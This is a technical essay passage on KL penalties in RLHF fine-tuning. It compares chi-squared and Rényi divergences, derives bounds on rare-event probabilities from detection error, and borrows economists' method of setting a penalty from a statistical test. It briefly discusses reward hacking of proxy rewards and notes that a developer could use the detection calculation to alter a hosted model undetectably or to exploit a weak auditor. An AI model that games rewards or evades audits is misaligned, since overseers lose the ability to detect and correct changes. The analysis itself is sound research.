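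One proposed remedy keeps the KL budget but changes the reference policy to a "pessimistic" imitator. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a policy within budget of this imitator is also within budget of the people it imitates. Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

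### Alternatives to KL

Another remedy is to change the divergence. KL charges a policy for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which grows slowly even when the ratio is huge. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ² = E_π[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] − 1

In the heavy-tailed example, as KL falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats, χ² rises from about 10,000 to 100 million, so a χ² penalty would strongly discourage that exploit.

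It also limits rare events more tightly. An inequality that Tang and colleagues prove for changes of distribution implies

q − p ≤ √[(1 + χ²) p(1 − p)]

The policy that always begins with "Certainly!" has a χ² of 999. A chi-squared budget just large enough to allow it would let an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model reach a probability of at most 3.2%. A KL budget just large enough, 6.9 nats, would let the same event reach 55%. Neither budget depends on whether the added probability goes to a greeting or a leak, but the chi-squared budget holds a rare leak to a much lower probability.

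Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee about true reward. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy, then, measuring both gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. In the language-model experiment, the reference policy's true reward was 16.37. Training raised it to 16.94 with a χ² penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, each at its best coefficient, and lowered it to 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread across the five random seeds of the KL runs, so most of the benefit came from using a penalty, not from which one was used.

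Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to DPO by changing one line of its objective, so that the implied reward includes the likelihood ratio as well as its logarithm. They prove that training can then compete with a good policy as long as the preference data covers that policy well, whereas comparable guarantees for DPO and PPO require the data to cover every policy that training might choose. They measure coverage by 1 + χ².

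Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL at order 1 and ln(1 + χ²) at order 2. Higher orders penalize large ratios more. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on proxy rewards that they had made heavy-tailed. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. At orders 2 to 10, it rose and mostly leveled off. The same contrast appeared when a policy searched for meaningless token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored highly. But every run used the same coefficient, and for a given policy the Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger penalty, which a higher KL coefficient could also provide.

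The simplest protection is to limit the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which depends only on the largest likelihood ratio. Best-of-n sampling does this, since it can't make any response more than n times as probable as under the base model. Under best-of-16, a one-in-a-million event can't exceed 16 in a million. Another policy with the same KL divergence, 1.84 nats, could raise it to 17%.

Newer work covers more divergences but hasn't settled on a replacement for KL. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyzes a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that KL in either direction and the Jensen–Shannon divergence all fail to keep a model's problem-solving strategies varied, and that Jensen–Shannon is the most vulnerable to excessive rewards. Its evidence on this point is a simplified theory and a network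 with 24 parameters. Lambert observes that alternatives to KL tend to appear in the literature and then are dropped from the next version of the same models.

Limiting chi-squared divergence instead of KL still sets a lower bound on how many responses a tester needs, because K can't exceed ln(1 + χ²). For 1% errors, the tester needs at least 4.5/ln(1 + χ²) responses on average.

### What undetectability guarantees

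Undetectability itself provides a guarantee that holds for any kind of change. Suppose a tester has whole transcripts of N responses, and the best possible test has a detection error of P_err. Take any event in the transcripts, with probability p under the reference policy and q under the tuned policy. One available test is to answer "tuned" whenever the event occurs. Its average error is ½(1 − q + p), which can't be lower than P_err, so

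q − p ≤ 1 − 2 P_err

The same argument with the answers reversed limits how far a probability can fall. At a detection error of 10%, no event's probability can change by more than 0.8, which guarantees little. The limit falls to 0.1 at an error of 45% and 0.01 at 49.5%. The event can be anything that depends on the text, including "at least one response leaks an address" or "a doctor reading these would object". Average harm can rise by at most 1 − 2 P_err times the worst harm a transcript could do, so the guarantee is weak when the worst case is very bad.

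The guarantee requires the best possible test. If an auditor's test finds no difference, a better one still might. The prompts must also come from the same source as those in actual use, or the test could again miss a change that appears only on rare prompts.

For rare events, the KL limit is tighter than the transcript guarantee. At 0.0033 nats per response and 1,000 responses, the detection error is 10%, so the transcript guarantee allows a leak to become 80 percentage points more likely to appear somewhere in the transcripts. The KL limit allows the probability of a leak to rise from one in a million to 6 in 10,000 per response, which gives a 46% chance of at least one leak in 1,000 independent responses. Relatedly, Cohen and colleagues object to limiting total variation distance during training because such a limit lets a policy move probability to actions the reference policy would never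 take.

The guarantee also covers only the stated number of responses. By the Gaussian formula, a detection error of 45% after 1,000 responses corresponds to about 0.00003 nats per response. After a million responses from the same policy, the error would be about 0.004%, and the transcript guarantee would allow almost any change. The KL limit would still hold for each response, but it would allow a leak expected once in a million responses to happen about 17 times.

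## Could a detection rule set the KL coefficient?

The calculations so far start from a KL budget and work out what a tester would notice. A developer could instead set a limit on how noticeable the change can be, then derive the budget K and the coefficient β from that limit. Economists have long used a similar procedure to choose a penalty on KL divergence in models of investors who doubt their own forecasts.

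### How economists choose their penalty

Stocks have paid so much more than bonds that standard theory can explain the gap only if investors are extremely risk-averse. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) considers instead that investors may doubt their model of the economy and want protection in case it is wrong. It proposes using a statistical test to set the strength of that doubt, which the theory requires as a number. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) applied the method to American consumption in *Doubts or Variability?*, and the QuantEcon lecture of the same name reworks their figures.

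The investor starts with a baseline model. In the simplest version, consumption grows by 0.495% a quarter on average, with random shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. An imagined opponent then picks a different model to make the investor as badly off as possible, but pays a penalty of θ for every nat of divergence from the baseline. The opponent's best choice is

worst-case probability ∝ baseline probability × exp(−value/θ)

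where the value measures how well off the investor would be. The optimal tuned policy in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) has the same form, with β in place of θ and the reward in place of minus the value.

Economists find θ by trial and error. Suppose they start with θ = 6. The worst-case model then lowers average growth by 0.083 percentage points a quarter and leaves the spread of the shocks unchanged, which is a divergence of 0.014 nats per quarter. Over the 235 quarters of growth recorded from 1948 to 2006, that adds up to about 3.3 nats of evidence, and a likelihood-ratio test would pick the wrong model 10% of the time. The data therefore don't rule out the worst case, and a cautious investor could reasonably fear it.

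With θ = 3, the 59-year record would contain 13 nats of evidence, and the detection error would be 0.5%. An investor who feared the resulting model would be ignoring that evidence, so the economists would reject θ = 3 and try a higher penalty.

The table gives the penalties that produce three error levels in each of two models of consumption, one where shocks have permanent effects and one where the effects fade.

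| Detection error | Nats in the whole record | Nats per quarter | θ if shocks last | θ if shocks fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.006 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.014 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 5.4 | 0.023 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

The same θ allows about 25 times as much divergence when shocks are permanent as when they fade, because a permanent shock matters more to the investor, so the opponent gains more by distorting it. Anderson and colleagues conclude that θ should change between settings. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent found that when they held the detection error fixed instead of θ, the two consumption models gave nearly identical asset prices.

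The coefficient β has the same problem in fine-tuning. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), for example, tested coefficients of 5, 50 and 500, far above the usual values, because its reward was a squared error with a large magnitude.

The method also limits how much doubt can explain. Anderson and colleagues calculated detection errors for a 200-quarter record and compared them with the market's reward for risk, measured as extra return per unit of volatility. The observed reward is about 0.25 a quarter. Doubts large enough to explain a reward of 0.20 give a detection error of 8%, and doubts large enough to explain 0.40 give an error of 0.2%. The researchers conclude that plausible doubts explain a substantial part of the stock premium but not all of it.

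RLHF budgets are very large by these standards. At a 5% error rate, the economists allow 5.4 nats over 59 years of data, while Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 to 10 nats in a single 24-token continuation.

### Why the economists' reasoning doesn't transfer directly

The economists discard a worst-case model with a low detection error because, if it were true, they would probably have detected it in the data by now. That reasoning doesn't apply to a tuned policy, which is something the developer trained rather than a hypothesis about the world. The developer already knows that it differs from the reference policy, and being identifiable from one response doesn't make it perform worse.

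The two settings also differ in how much data is available. Average growth is hard to estimate because the postwar economy provides only one history of 235 quarters, and the worst-case growth rate at a 20% error is only 1.7 standard errors below the measured average. QuantEcon describes worst cases with errors from 5% to 20% as inside or very near a band of two standard errors, but at 5% the gap is 3.3 standard errors. Anderson and colleagues' investor discounts the future, and so treats the doubt as permanent instead of waiting for data to settle it. A developer, however, can generate more responses to settle any doubt about whether the policy has changed.

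One lesson from the economists does carry over: a change that is hard to detect can do serious damage if its effects accumulate. In the worst case with a 10% error, growth is lower by an amount barely detectable in six decades of data, yet consumption is about 18% lower after 235 quarters. Accumulating effects also did serious damage in Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulation.

### What could serve as the record

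To copy the economists' method, a developer must choose which data a tester would use. The reward model's training data are the closest match, because they are limited and leave doubt about what people want. Suppose a developer has 60,000 comparisons and worries that the true reward function differs from the learned one. If the two functions give a labeler's choice probabilities that differ by δ, and both are near 50%, each comparison provides about 2δ² nats. A difference of half a percentage point on every comparison is enough to reach the 3.3 nats that correspond to a 10% error. If the functions differ on only 60 comparisons, the difference on each must be about 16 points. The two functions can differ by any amount where there are no comparisons.

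This test would be a sensible way to measure how far to distrust a reward model. The developer could look for the policy that does best under the worst reward function the data don't rule out. Aouad and colleagues describe an earlier theoretical result of this kind, in which a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the data cover the right responses. But the test measures the distance between reward functions, so it doesn't give a limit on the distance between policies, which β controls.

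*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) connects the penalty to another kind of indistinguishability. Differential privacy limits how much a policy can reveal about any one person's data by requiring that policies trained on nearly identical datasets be hard to tell apart. A policy could meet this requirement for every labeler's data and still be easy to tell from the base model.

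A deployment period is another candidate. *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* (Balter and Pelsser, 2015) proposes setting the economists' limit without using past data. The user picks a false-alarm rate, a detection rate and a future period over which the baseline should stay valid. A model counts as a plausible alternative if a test at the end of that period would detect it less often than the chosen rate. With the paper's typical choices of 5% false alarms and 80% detection, a constant shift in growth can reach 3.1 nats of KL over the whole period, close to the 3.3 nats above.

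For a language model, the period could run until the developer replaces the model. But a service that writes a million responses a day for 90 days would have to spread 3.3 nats over 90 million responses. The mean reward could rise by at most 0.0003 standard deviations, by the bound σ√(2K), so training would be pointless.

That leaves an audit sample, a stated number of responses that someone will examine before release or during a contract. Its size is still a choice, but the number at least corresponds to a check that people do.

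### The rule, worked through for 1,000 responses

Published RLHF recipes don't appear to set β by choosing a target detection error. Harris and colleagues' contest between an agent and a monitor comes close, since the risk of detection limits how far the agent's fine-tuning can go. Ordinary training could use a similar rule.

1. Choose the tester, including the prompts, the sampling temperature and the probabilities the tester can compute.
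2. Choose the number of responses N and the lowest acceptable detection error P_err.
3. Solve for the budget K.
4. Train the model, adjusting β until the measured KL divergence matches K.

For an ideal tester, the Gaussian formula P_err = Φ(−√(NK/2)) gives

K = 2z²/N

where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of P_err in one tail of a bell curve. For an error of 10%, z is 1.28 and 2z² is 3.3 nats. With N = 1,000, the budget is 0.0033 nats per response.

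A limit on KL divergence implies a value of β. Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, explains the same relation for the economists' models, where θ acts as the Lagrange multiplier on a fixed KL limit. In fine-tuning, β is the extra reward that one more nat would allow. If rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, reweighting them by exp(r/β) raises their mean by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence is then σ²/(2β²), so

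β = σ/√(2K)

The table applies these formulas at a 10% error, with σ = 1. The win rate is how often a response from the tuned policy would score higher than one from the reference policy.

| Responses the tester has | K per response (nats) | β at the optimum | Largest gain (standard deviations) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 2.6 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.033 | 3.9 | 0.26 | 57% |
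| 1,000 | 0.0033 | 12 | 0.08 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 0.000033 | 123 | 0.008 | 50.2% |

With 1,000 responses, training could raise the mean reward by at most 0.08 standard deviations, and the tuned policy would win 52% of comparisons, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' style models won 86% to 88%. The implied β of 12 is more than 100 times the 0.1 they used for news summaries, where the reward also had a standard deviation of 1.

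Keeping KL this low would be difficult but possible. With 1,024 responses, the typical error in measuring KL is 77% using raw log-likelihood ratios but roughly 4% using the k3 estimator, judging by Schulman's test at a similar divergence.

The Gaussian assumption matters too. By Pinsker's inequality, the detection error is at least 10% for any distribution if the total KL is at most 1.28 nats, or 0.0013 nats per response. With that stricter budget, the gain can't exceed 0.05 standard deviations. Anderson and colleagues also use a simpler formula, which in the Gaussian case is ½e^(−NK/4), but this is an upper limit on the error. So a developer who solved it for 10% would allow 6.4 nats in total, but the true error would be 3.6%.

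A better check is to measure the error rate after training. The developer could generate 100,000 responses from each policy, add up the log-likelihood ratios in groups of 1,000, and count how often the total favors the wrong policy. With 200 groups, a 10% error rate could be estimated to within about 2 percentage points. The check would also show whether the divergence comes from ordinary drift or from a few extreme responses.

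### Other ways to choose the budget

A developer could instead stop where the gold reward peaks, match the budget to the amount of preference data, or limit the probability of a particular bad event. The table compares these rules with the detection rule, using earlier examples where possible.

| Basis for the budget | What the developer has to supply | Example | K per response (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
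| Detection error | Tester, number of responses and error | 1,000 responses, 10% | 0.0033 |
| Gold-reward peak | True quality at several KL values | Best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2 | 6.25 |
| Preference data | Number of comparisons and how widely each applies | 60,000 comparisons, p = 0.01 | 7.1 |
| Bad event | Base rate and highest acceptable rate | From one in a million to one in 1,000 | 0.0059 |

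Stopping at the peak in measured response quality is the most direct rule for a developer who cares about that quality, but the developer has to repeat the measurements for each reward model and training method. The measurements also average over responses, so they could hide a rare but serious harm.

The data-based rule from Aouad and colleagues avoids the repeated measurements, but it depends on the unmeasured p, the chance that a response in the data suits a new prompt. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) shows that, with a given coefficient, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best penalized score grows only as 1/ε when ε is small. This statistical benefit of the KL penalty is unrelated to whether anyone could detect the change.

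More data lowers the KL budget under the detection rule and raises it under the data-based rule. Ten times as many audited responses cut the detection budget to a tenth, while ten times as many comparisons eventually add about 2.3 nats to the data-based budget. A growing product is likely to have more of both, since more users produce more outputs to audit and more feedback to train on.

| Audited responses, and comparisons | Detection budget (nats) | Data-based budget, p = 0.01 (nats) |
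|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of each | 0.0033 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 of each | 0.000033 | 7.6 |

With these settings, the two rules would agree only if there were about 14 audited responses and 14 comparisons. The disagreement makes sense because extra audited responses only help the tester detect that something changed. Comparisons are the relevant data for choosing how hard to optimize a reward, since the developer learns from them what people want.

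A limit on a bad event can produce a budget as small as the detection rule's, but a developer can defend the reason for it. Such a small budget still restricts all of the training to prevent one kind of harm. At 0.0059 nats, the mean reward can rise by at most 0.11 standard deviations, whatever the training is for. Penalizing or filtering out the event itself would leave the rest of the policy free to improve.

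The detection rule's advantage over the others is that it limits the change in the probability of any event in the transcripts without requiring a reward model, labels or a list of harms. But this limit is loose at the error rates economists usually choose. Raising the error rate to 49.5% would tighten it to one percentage point and would cut the largest possible gain from 0.08 standard deviations to 0.0008.

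### Objections to the rule

Critics could fairly call N arbitrary. Economists face the same difficulty. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (Pouzo and Presno, 2015) models foreign lenders who doubt their own model of Argentina's economy. Pouzo and Presno had data for 74 quarters, but they calculated the detection error for 240 quarters so that readers could compare it with earlier papers. The result was 31%, well above the 20% that they treated as acceptable. By the Gaussian formula, the error for 74 quarters would have been 39%. They also reported that it would take about 700 quarters of data to bring the error down to 20%.

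A convention can make results comparable even if it has no deeper justification, but the choice of convention matters far more in fine-tuning. Reducing the error rate from 20% to 5% changes the budget by less than a factor of four. The number of responses, N, could reasonably be 100 for a manual review or a million for an automated one, which changes the budget by a factor of 10,000. The rule is hard to defend unless something outside it, such as an audit contract, fixes N.

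The budget also assumes an ideal tester, which is unrealistic, so it is stricter than most auditors require. If a real auditor needed 20 times as many responses, the budget could rise to 0.066 nats and the largest gain to 0.36 standard deviations. But nobody has measured that multiple, and a better test could make it obsolete. Raising the budget for this reason would also be an odd way to run an audit, because the developer would gain from the auditor's weakness. A company could use the same calculation to change a hosted model secretly.

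The most serious objection is that developers usually want fine-tuning to be noticeable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the aim of RLHF as moving the model far enough to improve its behavior without leaving the range where the reward model is reliable. Someone who turns a text predictor into an assistant should hope that users notice the change within one response. The objection is decisive for this kind of training, because a rule that kept users close to chance at telling the two models apart over 1,000 responses would prevent the improvement along with the damage.

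It has less force when a developer wants to leave a model mostly as it is. Suppose a company has built a product on one release, and the developer needs to correct a narrow fault without changing anything else. The previous release is then the natural reference policy, and N can be the number of responses the company checks before it accepts an update. A detection budget would be a reasonable limit in this case, although the developer should still look separately for changes on rare prompts. But if the fault appears often enough, correcting it might use up the budget.

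### Reporting detectability and testing for side effects

Developers could, for example, report the detection error beside the KL divergence without using it to set β. They might give 0.05 nats per response and an error of 10% after 66 responses. If both figures come from the Gaussian formula, the error only restates the KL divergence in a more familiar unit. An error measured from the raw log-likelihood ratios adds information. For the earlier policy that occasionally prints a strange string, a measured error of almost 50% on one response would show readers that a single response rarely distinguishes it from the base model, despite its KL divergence of 10 nats.

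Another option is to limit only the changes that training wasn't supposed to make. Pouzo and Presno take a similar approach with their lenders, whose baseline and worst-case models differ mainly at very low levels of output, where Argentina is likely to default. They therefore propose a measure that compares chosen features of the two models instead of the whole distribution. In fine-tuning, a developer could choose features that should stay the same, such as how often the model refuses ordinary requests, and audit those, allowing trivial differences.

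The chain rule allows a more general version. If f is a feature that training should change, the total divergence splits into two parts:

K = KL of the feature + average KL of the response, given the feature

Suppose training is meant to make the model use bulleted lists, and it raises their frequency from 10% to 90% on every prompt. This change accounts for 1.76 nats of KL from the base model. If the measured total is 2.0 nats, the remaining 0.24 nats come from other changes. A tester who knew about the lists and ignored them would need about 14 responses to reach a 10% error. The developer could limit only that remainder, so the lists would not count against the budget. In the earlier example of a model that begins every response with "Certainly!", the remainder would be zero, although the total is 6.9 nats.

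The feature could be the reward score. At the exact optimum of the penalized objective, the log-likelihood ratio depends only on the prompt and the reward, so the remainder is zero. Any remainder in a real tuned policy is movement away from the base model that the reward didn't require. Measuring it would help compare training methods, since Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO, GRPO and DPO all achieved much less reward than was possible at their KL divergence.

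Estimating the remainder would take some care, because the developer needs the distribution of scores under both policies for each prompt. The estimate would also not reveal flaws in the reward model. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the resulting change in length is reflected in the score, so the calculation would count it as intended.
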